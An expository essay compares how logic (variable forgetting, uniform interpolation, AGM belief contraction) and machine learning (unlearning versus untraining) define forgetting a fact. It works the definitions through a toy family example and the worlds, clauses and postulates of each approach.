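# What it formally means for a learned system to have forgotten a fact

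## Facts, knowledge bases and trained networks

In logic and in machine learning, forgetting a fact means losing it while keeping as much as possible of everything else. Logicians study forgetting in knowledge bases, which are sets of sentences treated as known. Machine learning researchers study it in neural networks, the systems behind today's chatbots, and usually call deliberate forgetting "machine unlearning". The two fields define forgetting by quite different conditions, and machine learning has several competing definitions.

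Most early work on unlearning responded to laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, according to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026). Under these laws, people can demand the erasure of their personal data, sometimes after a company has already trained a network on it. More recent work also tries to remove hazardous knowledge from networks, such as knowledge that would help someone build a biological or chemical weapon.

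### One family, three facts

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, invented a family whose members include Wyatt, Xavier and Camila. Three facts about them are enough to fix the logical vocabulary:

- (a) Wyatt's father is Xavier.
- (b) Camila's husband is Xavier.
- (c) Camila's child is Wyatt.

There is also a rule: a and b together imply c. (The rule fails for stepchildren, but that makes no difference to the logic.)

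The signature of a logical language is its vocabulary. Predicate logic represents the parts of a sentence, so the signature here contains the three names and the relations "father", "husband" and "child". The general rule is that if Z is X's husband and Y's father, then Y is X's child. Propositional logic treats each fact as an indivisible atomic sentence, so the signature is just a, b and c, and the rule becomes $a \wedge b \rightarrow c$, where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\rightarrow$ means "implies".

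A world is an assignment of true or false to every atomic sentence. Three atomic sentences allow eight worlds. The rule excludes only the world where a and b are true and c is false, which leaves seven. Adding a to the rule leaves three, and adding b as well leaves exactly one. In that last world c is true. A consequence of a knowledge base is a sentence that is true in every world where the whole knowledge base is true, so c is a consequence of

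$$K = \{a,\; b,\; a \wedge b \rightarrow c\}$$

although nobody wrote c down. This is the point of the set-up, as Eiter and Kern-Isberner describe it in *A Brief Survey on Forgetting from a Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Perspective*: people state some beliefs explicitly, and a mechanical procedure derives the implicit ones. (Logicians call a world that makes K true a "model" of K. Machine learning researchers use the same word for a trained network, so "network" is the safer term there.)

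Removing b from K leaves three worlds again, with c true in two of them and false in the third. Neither c nor "not c" is now a consequence of K. This is ignorance about c, which is different from holding c false. The difference matters when someone tries to stop a system from asserting c by teaching it the opposite. In classical logic, adding "not c" to the original K excludes its one remaining world. A consequence has to be true in every world that is left, so when none is left, every sentence is a consequence, including c. No addition to a classical knowledge base ever takes a consequence away, so forgetting c requires removing something.

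The effect of deleting a fact depends on how the knowledge base is written. The knowledge base $\{a, b, c\}$ is true in the same single world as K, so the two have the same consequences. If c is deleted from $\{a, b, c\}$, it no longer follows, but deleting c from K changes nothing, because K never listed c and still entails it. Wu and colleagues therefore look at the deductive closure, the smallest set that contains the listed facts and everything the rules yield from them (they keep the rules in a separate set). The closure can contain facts that are not on the list.

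### What training leaves behind

A neural network consists of units, which hold numbers, and connections between them, each with a strength called its weight. A unit computes its number from those of the units that feed into it, each multiplied by the weight of its connection, plus the unit's own offset, called its bias. The network takes in numbers at one end and outputs numbers at the other. It has no list of facts from which one could be deleted.

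Training produces an array of numbers, the network's weights and biases. The developer starts with random values, feeds in an example, and compares the output with the desired one. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves it by a tiny amount. Training repeats this a vast number of times. In a network that generates text, the example is a stretch of text and the desired output is the next word or piece of a word. Suppose "Camila's child is Wyatt" is in the training text. Training makes "Wyatt" a little more probable after "Camila's child is" by shifting an enormous number of weights very slightly, and many of those weights shift again for the next sentence, which may be about an unrelated subject.

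In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), the philosophers Ramsey, Stich and Garon used two toy networks to illustrate the consequence for forgetting. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it on sixteen propositions, such as "Dogs have fur", until it gave more than 0.9 for every true one and less than 0.1 for every false one. It also gave the right answer for "Cats have legs", which was not in the training set. No weight or unit stood for a single proposition, and each contributed to the answers to many. They then trained Network B on the same sixteen propositions plus one more. In the older way of representing memory, a diagram of labelled nodes and links, the seventeenth proposition would be one extra node with its links, which could be cut out again, whereas Networks A and B differed throughout.

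Some of that difference may be unrelated to the seventeenth proposition. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that two training runs on identical data also end in somewhat different weights if they start from different random values. This makes it even harder to find a fact by comparing two networks.

Ramsey and colleagues used the toy network to argue that if human memory works like this, common sense is wrong about beliefs. Common sense allows that Henry could wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. They also recorded the objection that each proposition might have its own separate code in the network, though not an obvious one. Later work on language networks has mostly gone against this objection. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) shows that the same fact depends on different weights under different tasks, and *Factual Retrieval in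 LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reports what its title states. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives some evidence for the objection. It describes two small components in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, an early text-generating network, that respond to the name Kobe Bryant. Suppressing them made the network much less likely to predict basketball as the player's sport and hardly affected other examples, so some facts may be fairly local. Even then, the researchers found a direction in the weights that raises the probability of a word, and it takes further work to say which sentences depend on it. Their results also agree with earlier findings that one can edit a fact at a place where the network does not store it.

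It is easier to estimate how much knowledge a network can hold than to find where the network stores it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) collects estimates of between two and four bits of knowledge per parameter (a weight or a bias). At two bits, a network with eight billion parameters would have room for about two gigabytes.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, offers a way to say that a network knows something without settling whether it has a mind. A thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees, and one can say so without crediting it with a mental life; "know" can have a similarly thin sense for networks. Chalmers also separates standing beliefs from active ones. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. In a network, the counterpart of that standing belief would be in the weights, while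 the counterpart of an active thought would be in the activations, the numbers its units hold while it processes an input. Forgetting concerns the weights, so if a user types a and b into the prompt and the network outputs c, the output is little evidence of whether c was there to be forgotten. Chalmers considers it an open challenge to read standing beliefs off the weights as sentences, and any claim that a network knows c depends on the procedure chosen for doing so (a readout).

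### Four things one might want gone

Someone who wants a system to forget about Camila's child might mean that it should forget the sentence c. A knowledge base has forgotten c in this sense when c no longer follows from it, which for K requires removing at least one of a, b and the rule. Logicians call this operation contraction. The question whether Wyatt is Camila's child still makes sense afterwards, but the knowledge base doesn't settle it.

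The target might instead be the symbol. Then c is removed from the signature, and every consequence that does not mention c stays, an operation known as variable forgetting. Both a and b survive, but the rule is lost because it cannot be stated without c. The question about Camila's child can no longer be expressed in the language. Eiter and Kern-Isberner illustrate the contrast with white wine. One can drop all information about it, or only the claim that it goes well with fish. They warn against confusing the two, and note that most of the logical literature on forgetting is about symbols.

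Machine learning researchers more often start from a training example, such as a web page that states c. Deleting the page from the stored data does not change the weights of a network that has already trained on it. The forget set contains the examples that someone wants the network to forget, and the rest of the training data is the retain set.

The influence of the page is the difference it made to the network. Triantafillou and colleagues take over a measure for one part of it, the memorization score. For a training example with input $x$ and correct output $y$,

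$$\text{mem} = \Pr[f(x) = y \mid \text{trained with the example}] - \Pr[f(x) = y \mid \text{trained without it}],$$

where $f$ is the network and the probabilities range over the randomness of training. A photograph of a cat with the label "chair" has a high score, since no network would call that cat a chair unless the example was in its training data. The page about Camila may well have a low one. Suppose that 90 in 100 networks trained with the page complete "Camila's child is" correctly, and that 85 in 100 trained without it also do, because other pages in the retain set state c, or state a and b. The score is then 0.05. Removing the page's influence from a network would bring it into line with a retrained network, one trained from scratch on the retain set only, and most retrained networks would still output "Wyatt".

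So a network can lose the influence of an example but keep the fact. It can also stop producing c while the page still affects its answers about other people, an effect known as cross-influence. Triantafillou and colleagues propose the term "untraining" for removing the influence of given examples, and reserve "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour that those examples represent. On their account, a person who demands erasure under data protection law is asking for untraining. Someone who wants a network without knowledge of nerve agents needs unlearning, because no one can collect every page that contributed to that knowledge.

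### The act and the condition

"Forgetting" can name a process or the resulting state, and philosophers disagree about which is basic. Timothy Williamson holds that forgetting is always a process. In *Forgetting*, Frise replies with the example of someone who once studied a list of astrophysics terms and now fails to reproduce them. The process that removed the terms ended long ago, but Frise argues that the person is forgetting them now. Frise therefore treats the state as basic and the process as an increase in that state.

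The formal work also distinguishes the operation of forgetting from the condition of having forgotten. Contraction is an operation that takes one knowledge base and returns another. An unlearning algorithm takes a trained network and a forget set and returns new weights. An engineer can run the algorithm correctly and still get a network that has not forgotten the fact. According to *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), a fact that a network no longer recalls directly after unlearning often remains recoverable by reasoning from related facts. A network can also forget without anyone performing such an operation. In *Forgetting is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) treat forgetting as an accidental effect of ordinary training that occurs whenever an update destroys information the learner had. When they trained a small network on one classification task and then on new classes, their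 measure of forgetting rose sharply when the new classes were introduced.

They insist that not every lost belief is a forgotten one. If it turns out that Camila has no children and a system takes this in, it stops holding c for a good reason, and it has forgotten nothing. (A learner that updates its probabilities exactly as Bayes' theorem prescribes never forgets at all on their definition, however often it changes its mind; they prove this.)

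A system can forget only what it once knew. Frise makes prior learning a condition of forgetting, and the memory scientists Davis, Loftus and colleagues (2007), in *Forgetting*, give the example of a hotel room number from thirty years ago, which probably never entered long-term memory and so has not been forgotten. Similarly, the knowledge base $\{a,\; a \wedge b \rightarrow c\}$ might be what remains of K after someone gave up b, or it might belong to someone who never heard about Camila's marriage, and its contents are the same in both cases. To say that a system has forgotten c is therefore to say that it knew c at an earlier moment, does not know it at a later one, and did not simply correct itself in between. A person who demands erasure mostly cares about the later moment, which is why a retrained network can serve as a standard for forgetting even though it was never trained on the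 page.

It is harder to say how much has to be gone at the later moment. In the everyday sense of forgetting, very little does. For Frise, a quiz contestant who cannot come up with James Monroe has forgotten the name but still knows it. Someone who wants data erased needs more than this, and Frise's other kind of forgetting, where the information is inaccessible from within, comes closer. A man who watches footage of what he did a year ago has not thereby remembered it, and by the same reasoning a network that finds Camila's family tree with a search tool may still have forgotten it. Davis and colleagues describe the most demanding standard, under which every physical change that made up the memory has to return to its original state, because any residue might allow some later retrieval. They doubt that anyone could ever prove this of a brain.

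What must be true of a system for it to have forgotten c, and who could check? A member of the public can only query a network. Its owner can inspect the weights and, with the data and the money, retrain it from scratch. The owner also has a large advantage over a memory scientist, because the owner can keep a copy of the earlier network and list every weight that has changed. But the list would contain only numbers, as it did for Networks A and B, and no entry would be labelled as c.

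## Forgetting as removing a symbol from the language

A network has no entry labelled as c. A knowledge base does have a symbol for it, and logicians can state exactly what should remain when that symbol goes. Their method descends from a rule that George Boole published in 1854 for eliminating middle terms, which link the premises of an argument but do not appear in its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to George Boole* applies it to the premises that all X is Y and all Y is Z. In Boole's notation an expression equal to 0 stands for a class with no members, so the two premises together become

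$$x(1-y) + y(1-z) = 0.$$

The statements "all X is Y" and "all Y is Z" together give the equation $x(1-y) + y(1-z) = 0$. Replacing $y$ with 1 on the left side leaves $1-z$, and replacing it with 0 leaves $x$. Multiplying the two results and setting the product to 0 eliminates $y$ and gives $x(1-z) = 0$, which means that all X is Z. A product is 0 whenever at least one factor is 0, so the multiplication joins the statements $1-z = 0$ and $x = 0$ with "or".

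Researchers have rediscovered the operation several times since, according to Eiter and Kern-Isberner, and Lin and Reiter brought it into artificial intelligence in 1994. Let $\top$ be a sentence that is always true and $\bot$ one that is always false, let $\vee$ mean "or" and $\neg$ mean "not", and treat K as one long sentence with its members joined by "and". Forgetting c from K then gives

$$\text{forget}(K, c) = K[c/\top] \vee K[c/\bot],$$

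where $K[c/\top]$ is K with $\top$ in place of every c.

In the family example, K is $\{a,\; b,\; a \wedge b \rightarrow c\}$. Replacing c with $\top$ makes the rule true whatever a and b are, which leaves $a \wedge b$. Replacing c with $\bot$ makes the rule contradict a and b, so the whole sentence is false. Joining the two results with "or" gives $a \wedge b$. Xavier is still Wyatt's father and Camila's husband, but the rule connecting these facts to c is gone.

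Forgetting b, Camila's marriage, instead leaves a and c. Substituting $\top$ for b turns K into $a \wedge (a \rightarrow c)$, which is equivalent to $a \wedge c$, and substituting $\bot$ makes K false. K does not state c explicitly, and deleting b would have lost it. Variable forgetting keeps c because c is a consequence of K that does not mention b.

Lin and Reiter wanted the operation for agents that act in a changing world, as Delgrande explains in *A Knowledge Level Account of Forgetting* (2017). Such an agent should be able to drop its records of earlier actions and situations without losing anything those records imply about the present or the future.

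### Worlds, clauses and consequences

Forgetting can also be described in terms of worlds. The sentence $K[c/\top]$ is true in a world if K is true there once c is set to true, and $K[c/\bot]$ is true if K is true there once c is set to false. So forget(K, c) is true in the worlds where K is true, in the worlds that differ from one of these only on c, and in no others. K was true in a single world, where a, b and c are all true. Forgetting c adds the world where a and b are true and c is false. The two worlds are the same in the smaller signature, which lacks c.

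Resolution reaches the same result by working on sentences. It requires a knowledge base made of clauses, which are atomic sentences and negated atomic sentences joined by "or". The family rule is the clause $\neg a \vee \neg b \vee c$. From a clause $\alpha \vee c$ and a clause $\beta \vee \neg c$, resolution derives $\alpha \vee \beta$. Forgetting c means deriving every clause that can be derived in this way and then deleting every clause that mentions c. Suppose the truth values of all the other atomic sentences are fixed. Some value of c then makes every clause that mentions c true, unless one clause $\alpha \vee c$ requires c to be true because $\alpha$ is false, and another clause $\beta \vee \neg c$ requires c to be false because $\beta$ is false. In exactly that case, the derived clause $\alpha \vee \beta$ is false.

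No clause in K contains $\neg c$, so there is nothing to derive, and forgetting c just deletes the rule. If K also contained $c \rightarrow d$, where d is "Camila has a child", resolution would combine its clause form, $\neg c \vee d$, with the family rule to give $\neg a \vee \neg b \vee d$, or $a \wedge b \rightarrow d$. This new rule would replace both rules about c. The knowledge base would still entail that Camila has a child, but it would no longer determine whether the child is Wyatt.

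The remaining description uses prime implicates. A prime implicate of K is a clause that K entails and that has no shorter part K also entails. The prime implicates of K are a, b and c. The rule is not one of them, because K entails c, which is a shorter part of the rule. Keeping only the prime implicates without c leaves a and b. This works in general because every consequence without c is equivalent to a set of clauses without c, and each of those clauses contains a prime implicate, which must also be without c.

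Several properties follow, most of which go back to Lin and Reiter. Every world of K is also a world of the result, because c is either true or false in it, so one of the two substituted versions of K is true there. Forgetting therefore never adds a belief. Atomic sentences can be forgotten in any order with the same result, since forgetting c and then d joins the same four substituted versions of K as forgetting d and then c. Consequences that do not mention c are the same before and after, because each world of the result is a world of K or the twin of one, and a sentence without c has the same truth value in a world and its twin.

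The result also depends only on what K entails. Forgetting c turns both K and the equivalent list $\{a, b, c\}$ into $\{a, b\}$, whereas deleting the entry c works only on the second. If K is consistent, neither c nor $\neg c$ follows from the result, because for each world the result allows, it also allows the world that differs only in c. If someone has already added $\neg c$ to K to suppress c, K has no worlds, and forgetting c leaves the contradiction in place.

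Lang, Liberatore and Marquis introduced a finer operation in 2003, literal forgetting, which treats c and $\neg c$ separately:

$$\text{forgetLit}(K, c) = K[c/\top] \vee (\neg c \wedge K).$$

Forgetting just the positive literal c adds twins only for the worlds of K where c is true. Eiter and Kern-Isberner give the example of a menu that must include red or white wine, where fish requires white and beef requires red. Forgetting the variable "fish" removes the rule about fish. Forgetting only the positive literal "fish" changes nothing, because taking the fish off any permitted menu leaves a permitted menu. If K entails c, however, c is true in every world of K, so literal forgetting and variable forgetting add the same twins.

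*Dual Forgetting Operators in the Context of Weakest Sufficient and Strongest Necessary Conditions* (Doherty and Szałas, 2023) proposes a variant for cases where variable forgetting leaves too little. In its example, a physical system has to keep its temperature or its pressure low, and the temperature sensor breaks. Forgetting "low temperature" from "low temperature or low pressure" leaves a sentence that is always true, which gives the system's operators no guidance. Joining the two substituted versions with "and" instead gives "low pressure", which the operators now have to ensure. This variant is useful for requirements but not for known facts. For K and c, one of the two versions is $a \wedge b$ and the other is false, so joining them with "and" gives a contradiction, which entails everything, including c. The same happens whenever a knowledge base entails the sentence to be forgotten.

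### Facts, relations and names

Propositional logic treats c as a unit. In predicate logic the fact that John is a student, student(John), has parts, and it can follow from a sentence that does not contain it. "Everyone is a student", or $\forall x\, \text{student}(x)$, entails student(John) but offers no occurrence of student(John) to replace. In their definition of fact forgetting, Lin and Reiter therefore begin by splitting each occurrence of the relation into two cases, John and everyone else:

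$$\text{student}(x) \;\text{ becomes }\; (x = \text{John} \wedge \text{student(John)}) \vee (x \neq \text{John} \wedge \text{student}(x)).$$

The two sides are equivalent, so this changes nothing yet. Now student(John) is there to replace. With $\top$ in its place, the sentence becomes "everyone is either John or a student". With $\bot$, it becomes "everyone is a student and is not John", which is false because John is someone. Joining the two with "or" gives

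$$\forall x\, (x \neq \text{John} \rightarrow \text{student}(x)),$$

or "everyone except John is a student". The exception leaves it open whether John is a student. Forgetting the same fact from "John is not a student, but everyone else is" produces the same sentence, so a reader cannot tell from the result which of the two was there before.

In two more of Lin and Reiter's examples, forgetting student(John) leaves a sentence that is always true. The original sentences are "someone is a student" and "John is a student, or Joe is a student, or John is a teacher". Both are true whenever John is a student, so once the truth of student(John) is left open, neither rules out any possible world.

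In the family example, forgetting a fact removes less than propositional forgetting does. Forgetting that Wyatt is Camila's child leaves a, b and the general rule about husbands and fathers, with an exception for Camila and Wyatt. The relation "child" stays in the language, and the rule still applies to every other family.

Lin and Reiter also define forgetting a whole relation. The worlds of the result are those that agree with some world of the knowledge base on everything except that relation. In symbols, one replaces the relation with a variable R and puts "there is some relation R such that" in front. If the knowledge base is "John or Joe is a student, and John is a teacher", forgetting "student" leaves only "John is a teacher". In the family, forgetting "child" leaves a and b and removes the general rule altogether. (Ordinary predicate logic has no variables for relations, and some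 results have no equivalent in it.)

The name of an individual can also be forgotten. Delgrande uses "and" to join all the sentences that mention the name, replaces the name with a variable, and adds "there is someone such that" in front. Forgetting John turns "John and Sue are students" into "someone is a student, and Sue is a student", which is equivalent to "Sue is a student". If the knowledge base also includes the fact that John and Sue are different people, the result implies that there is a student other than Sue.

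Eiter and Kern-Isberner call this anonymization. They recall Immanuel Kant, who dismissed a servant named Lampe and then preserved the name by writing a note that it must be forgotten completely. Delgrande's method does remove the name, but only the name. The same "someone" replaces it in every sentence, so the links between the sentences survive. After forgetting Wyatt, the family knowledge base still entails that Camila has a child whose father is Xavier. If it had also recorded Wyatt's employer and date of birth, it would still link both to that unnamed child, and anyone who knows the family could work out the name.

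### A smaller language

Forgetting an atomic sentence, a relation or a name removes a piece of vocabulary. Delgrande (2015), in *Towards a Knowledge Level Analysis of Forgetting*, takes this to be the essence of forgetting, and the 2017 paper works the idea out in detail. Let $\sigma$ be the signature of K and $\rho$ the part of it to be forgotten. Then

$$F(K, \rho) = Cn(K) \cap L_{\sigma \setminus \rho},$$

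where $Cn(K)$ is the set of all consequences of K and $L_{\sigma \setminus \rho}$ is the set of all sentences in the remaining vocabulary. In words, take everything that follows from K and keep what one can still express.

Under Delgrande's definition, Boole's substitution is one way to compute the result in propositional logic. Delgrande argues that the substitution should never have been the definition of forgetting, because it does not carry over to many other logics. The new definition gives a unique result in any logic where premises follow from themselves, adding premises never removes a consequence, and whatever follows from consequences is itself a consequence.

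The result of forgetting depends on how much the logic can deduce. One of Delgrande's cases is first-degree entailment, a weak logic in which a contradiction does not entail everything. In that logic, forgetting an atomic sentence means deleting the clauses that mention it. Forgetting b from the clauses a, b and $\neg a \vee \neg b \vee c$ leaves only a, without c, because c does not follow from the three clauses in this logic.

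The set $F(K, \rho)$ is usually infinite, so in practice one wants a finite sentence that summarizes it, which logicians call a uniform interpolant. Jung, Koopmann and Knorr (2025) define a uniform interpolant of K for a given signature as a sentence that K entails, that uses only symbols from that signature, and that entails every consequence of K in those symbols. They state that the most common notion of forgetting is equivalent to computing a uniform interpolant. For K and the signature $\{a, b\}$, the uniform interpolant is $a \wedge b$. Delgrande distinguishes forgetting from uniform interpolation because the set of consequences always exists, whereas a uniform interpolant may not.

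Delgrande's definition excludes one kind of forgetting, Lin and Reiter's forgetting of a fact, because a fact such as student(John) is built from two symbols and is not itself a member of the signature. Adapting the definition to keep every consequence that does not contain student(John) would not remove the fact, since one of those consequences, "there is someone who is identical to John and is a student", entails it. Delgrande concludes that removing a fact calls for contraction, the operation of giving up a belief, and that Lin and Reiter's "everyone except John" is best seen as an instance of contraction. Similarly, Rajaratnam, Levesque and colleagues (2014) modelled agents that can forget as well as learn, and found that this forgetting behaves like contraction and differs from Lin and Reiter's logical forgetting.

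### Synonyms and missing rules

Paraphrases are a problem for atomic sentences too. If the family's signature also contains an atomic sentence e, "Camila is a parent of Wyatt", and K also contains the rule that c and e are equivalent, then forgetting c leaves a, b and e. The system can no longer use c to state that Camila's child is Wyatt, but it can still state the equivalent e. Forgetting the relation "child" likewise achieves little if the language also has "parent" and a rule connects the two.

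A synonym need not be a single word. Jung and colleagues discuss explicit definitions, in which a knowledge base entails that a symbol is equivalent to some longer expression that does not contain it. Whenever the rules define c in this way, forgetting c leaves its definition as well supported as before, because the definition is a sentence without c. (The equivalence has to come from the rules. In K every atomic sentence is true, so they are all trivially equivalent to one another, and nobody would call Camila's marriage a synonym for Wyatt's parentage.)

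Adding a missing rule can undo forgetting just as a synonym can. Forgetting c from K leaves a and b. Anyone who adds the rule $a \wedge b \rightarrow c$ can deduce c again, and most adults could supply this rule because they know how marriage and parentage usually fit together. Variable forgetting does not prevent this in general. Let $\psi$ be any sentence without c. If K is consistent, adding the rule $\psi \rightarrow c$ after forgetting c makes c deducible again exactly when K entailed $\psi$. This is because every world of the result has a matching world, also in the result, that differs at most in c and makes c false. The rule excludes all the worlds where c is false only if $\psi$ is true in every one of them. Since $\psi$ does not mention c, this happens exactly when K entails $\psi$. So every rule that would have yielded c from the rest of what K entailed still does.

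This complicates a use that Jung and colleagues mention, information hiding, in which someone publishes a knowledge base without disclosing anything about a private part of its vocabulary. They consider a uniform interpolant a good candidate for publication because it keeps as much information as possible about the remaining symbols. But that information includes every synonym of a private symbol and every premise from which an informed reader could work back to it.

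Delgrande's 2015 paper describes forgetting in this sense as a loss of the ability to express information about the domain, rather than a loss of the information as such. The survival of e is therefore not a failure, since the definition keeps every consequence that does not mention c, and e is one. The 2017 paper adds, however, that the content of an agent's beliefs shrinks along with the language.

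Forgetting c removes more than a label, as putting c back into the signature shows. Neither c nor $\neg c$ then follows from $\{a, b\}$. If the system now learns $c \rightarrow g$, where g is "Wyatt is entitled to Camila's pension", it cannot deduce g, although it could have done so from K. Forgetting removed the connection between c and everything else, and restoring the symbol does not restore that connection. In the original signature, the number of worlds rises from one to two, which is the smallest change that could leave c open. Forgetting c in this way is enough for a person who wants the system to stop reasoning with c and will not supply the connection again.

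On Delgrande's account, the result of forgetting is also unique. Nayak, Chen and Lin describe forgetting as projecting knowledge into a less expressive language, and logic alone determines the result of that projection. Discarding a belief, by contrast, also means removing some of the beliefs that support it, and choosing which ones to remove requires a criterion from outside logic.

Still, signature reduction is a poor way to forget a single fact, as an example from Delgrande shows. Suppose a knowledge base records that hummingbirds arrive in British Columbia when the salmonberry flowers, and this stops being true. Correcting it by forgetting vocabulary would mean forgetting either hummingbirds, including their size and colouring, or salmonberries, including everything else known about the shrub. The same problem arises when the family example is written in predicate logic, where c is expressed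 using the names Camila and Wyatt and the relation "child". Forgetting any of these removes far more than c. Forgetting c looks like a small change to the vocabulary only in propositional logic, where a single symbol stands for the whole fact.

Whether c is lost therefore depends on what the reader already knows. A reader with a dictionary and an ordinary knowledge of families can still infer c from a knowledge base that contains a and b, so I see no good sense in which the knowledge base has forgotten c for that reader.

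The obvious repair is to forget more symbols. The synonym e can be removed along with c, in either order. To guard against the missing rule, one must also forget a or b. Forgetting b and c leaves a, while forgetting a and c leaves b. The rule cannot yield c from either result, and there is no logical reason to prefer one over the other. Anyone who wants to keep c from being derived again has to choose between them, which is the kind of choice Nayak and colleagues associate with discarding a belief.

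## Forgetting as giving up a belief

Logic alone does not settle whether to give up a or b. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory of how to make such choices reasonably, now known by their initials, AGM. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) still describes it as the dominant approach to belief change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier worked on changes in legal codes. The problem there is much the same, because a rule that is struck out still applies if other rules imply it.

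AGM describes an agent by a belief set, which contains all of its consequences. For the family, the belief set is $B = Cn(K)$, and it contains c whether or not anyone wrote c down. No real person believes every consequence of their beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi takes a belief set to contain what someone is committed to believing.

Contraction by a sentence p turns B into a belief set $B \div p$ that lacks p. Expansion adds p and everything that follows from B and p together, so $B + p = Cn(B \cup \{p\})$. The theory has six basic postulates for contraction, in which $Cn(\varnothing)$ is the set of tautologies, the sentences true in every world.

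| Postulate | In words | In symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closure | The result contains all its consequences. | $B \div p = Cn(B \div p)$ |
| Success | The result does not contain p, unless p is a tautology. | If $p \notin Cn(\varnothing)$, then $p \notin B \div p$ |
| Inclusion | Contraction adds no beliefs. | $B \div p \subseteq B$ |
| Vacuity | If p was not a belief, nothing changes. | If $p \notin B$, then $B \div p = B$ |
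| Extensionality | Logically equivalent sentences give the same result. | If $p \leftrightarrow q \in Cn(\varnothing)$, then $B \div p = B \div q$ |
| Recovery | Adding p back restores every original belief. | $B \subseteq (B \div p) + p$ |

The first five postulates allow an agent to give up far too much. An agent could satisfy all five by dropping every belief except the tautologies whenever it is asked to drop one. The recovery postulate is meant to prevent this.

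Two supplementary postulates deal with giving up "p and q", which requires giving up at least one of the two. Under conjunctive overlap, $(B \div p) \cap (B \div q) \subseteq B \div (p \wedge q)$, any belief that would survive giving up p and would also survive giving up q survives giving up "p and q". Under conjunctive inclusion, if giving up "p and q" removes p, then every belief that survives also survives giving up p alone: if $p \notin B \div (p \wedge q)$, then $B \div (p \wedge q) \subseteq B \div p$.

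### Adding the most plausible worlds

The postulates restrict contraction without saying how to carry it out. One way to do so starts from a ranking of worlds by plausibility. The worlds of B come first, all equal, and every other world is less plausible than they are. Contraction by p keeps the worlds of B and adds the most plausible worlds where p is false:

$$[B \div p] = [B] \cup \min([\neg p]),$$

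where $[B]$ is the set of worlds in which all of B is true and $\min$ picks out the most plausible members of a set. (If B does not contain p, some world of B already makes p false, and nothing changes.) Straccia and Casini (2024), in *Belief Change based on Knowledge Measures*, restate the central result about this method for a finite signature. An operation satisfies all the postulates, including the supplementary ones, exactly when some ranking of this kind produces it.

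In the family example, B is true in just one world, where a, b and c all hold. There are four worlds where c is false, and what the system still believes depends on which of them it adds.

| World added, with c false | What the system still believes |
| --- | --- |
| a and b both true | a and b, but not the rule |
| only a true | a, the rule, and "b if and only if c" |
| only b true | b, the rule, and "a if and only if c" |
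| a and b both false | the rule, and that a, b and c are all true or all false |

These four results are the remainders of B with respect to c, which are the largest subsets of B that do not imply c. Admitting more worlds means holding fewer beliefs, so a subset that does not imply c is as large as possible when it admits only one world where c is false. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson defined contraction using a selection function, which picks the best remainders. The agent keeps the beliefs that all the selected remainders share. They called this partial meet contraction and proved that it is the only kind of contraction that satisfies the six basic postulates.

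Selecting just one remainder loses the least, but it gives the system too many beliefs if it later learns that c is false. Suppose B contains no opinion on whether it rained yesterday. Contraction by c adds a single world where c is false, and in that world it either rained or it didn't. When the system learns that c is false, only that world is left, so it acquires an opinion about the rain and about everything else. Selecting all the remainders leaves the system with too few beliefs. Contraction then adds every world where c is false, and all of them remain when the system learns that c is false, so it believes only "not c" and its consequences. Reasonable contractions mostly lie between these extremes.

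Straccia and Casini rank worlds by probability. To give up a sentence, they add the most probable worlds in which it is false to those the knowledge base already allows. They measure the information in a sentence as $-\log_2$ of its probability, so a less probable sentence contains more information. In their example, a knowledge base about birds entails that they fly and has a probability of 0.35. Giving up "they fly" adds two worlds, each with a probability of 0.2. The knowledge base's probability rises to 0.75, and its information falls from about 1.5 bits to 0.4. They also prove that a suitable choice of probabilities reproduces any AGM contraction.

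The same measure works for the family if all eight worlds count equally. B then holds three bits. Admitting one world where c is false removes one bit, and admitting all four removes $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits.

### Contracting a list

A belief set does not distinguish beliefs held in their own right from beliefs that only follow from others. Anyone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* is also committed to "Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*", but only because of the belief about Shakespeare. To represent this difference, logicians use belief bases, which list only the beliefs an agent holds in their own right. Contraction removes entries from the list, and the agent also loses any derived beliefs that no longer follow from the remaining entries.

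Suppose the base is $\{a,\; b,\; c,\; a \wedge b \rightarrow c\}$. Its remainders with respect to c are the largest parts of the list that do not imply c:

- $\{a,\; b\}$
- $\{a,\; a \wedge b \rightarrow c\}$
- $\{b,\; a \wedge b \rightarrow c\}$

So to give up c, the agent must also give up a, b or the rule. Each choice leaves a different remainder. If the agent has no preference among the three remainders and keeps only what they share, it keeps nothing.

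Another method, kernel contraction, uses the kernels of the list, which are the minimal subsets that imply c. In this example, the kernels are $\{c\}$ and $\{a,\; b,\; a \wedge b \rightarrow c\}$. Removing at least one entry from each kernel leaves a list that no longer implies c. Every partial meet contraction of a base is also a kernel contraction, but some kernel contractions are not partial meet contractions.

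Gärdenfors proposed choosing by epistemic entrenchment, which ranks beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation. A law of nature explains more than a single fact does, so we should usually give up the fact first. By that reasoning, we keep the family rule and give up either a or b.

Entrenchment also affects the two problems that variable forgetting left open. The first is that a reader who supplies the family rule can deduce c again from a and b. Contraction prevents this if it keeps the rule and gives up a or b. The second is the synonym e, "Camila is a parent of Wyatt". The success postulate guarantees only that c no longer follows, so an agent could keep e and give up the equivalence between c and e, which would be absurd. If the equivalence is sufficiently entrenched, the agent must give up e as well. Both solutions depend on the right entrenchment ranking, and Almeida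 and Casals point out that AGM offers little guidance on how to obtain one from users, data or experts.

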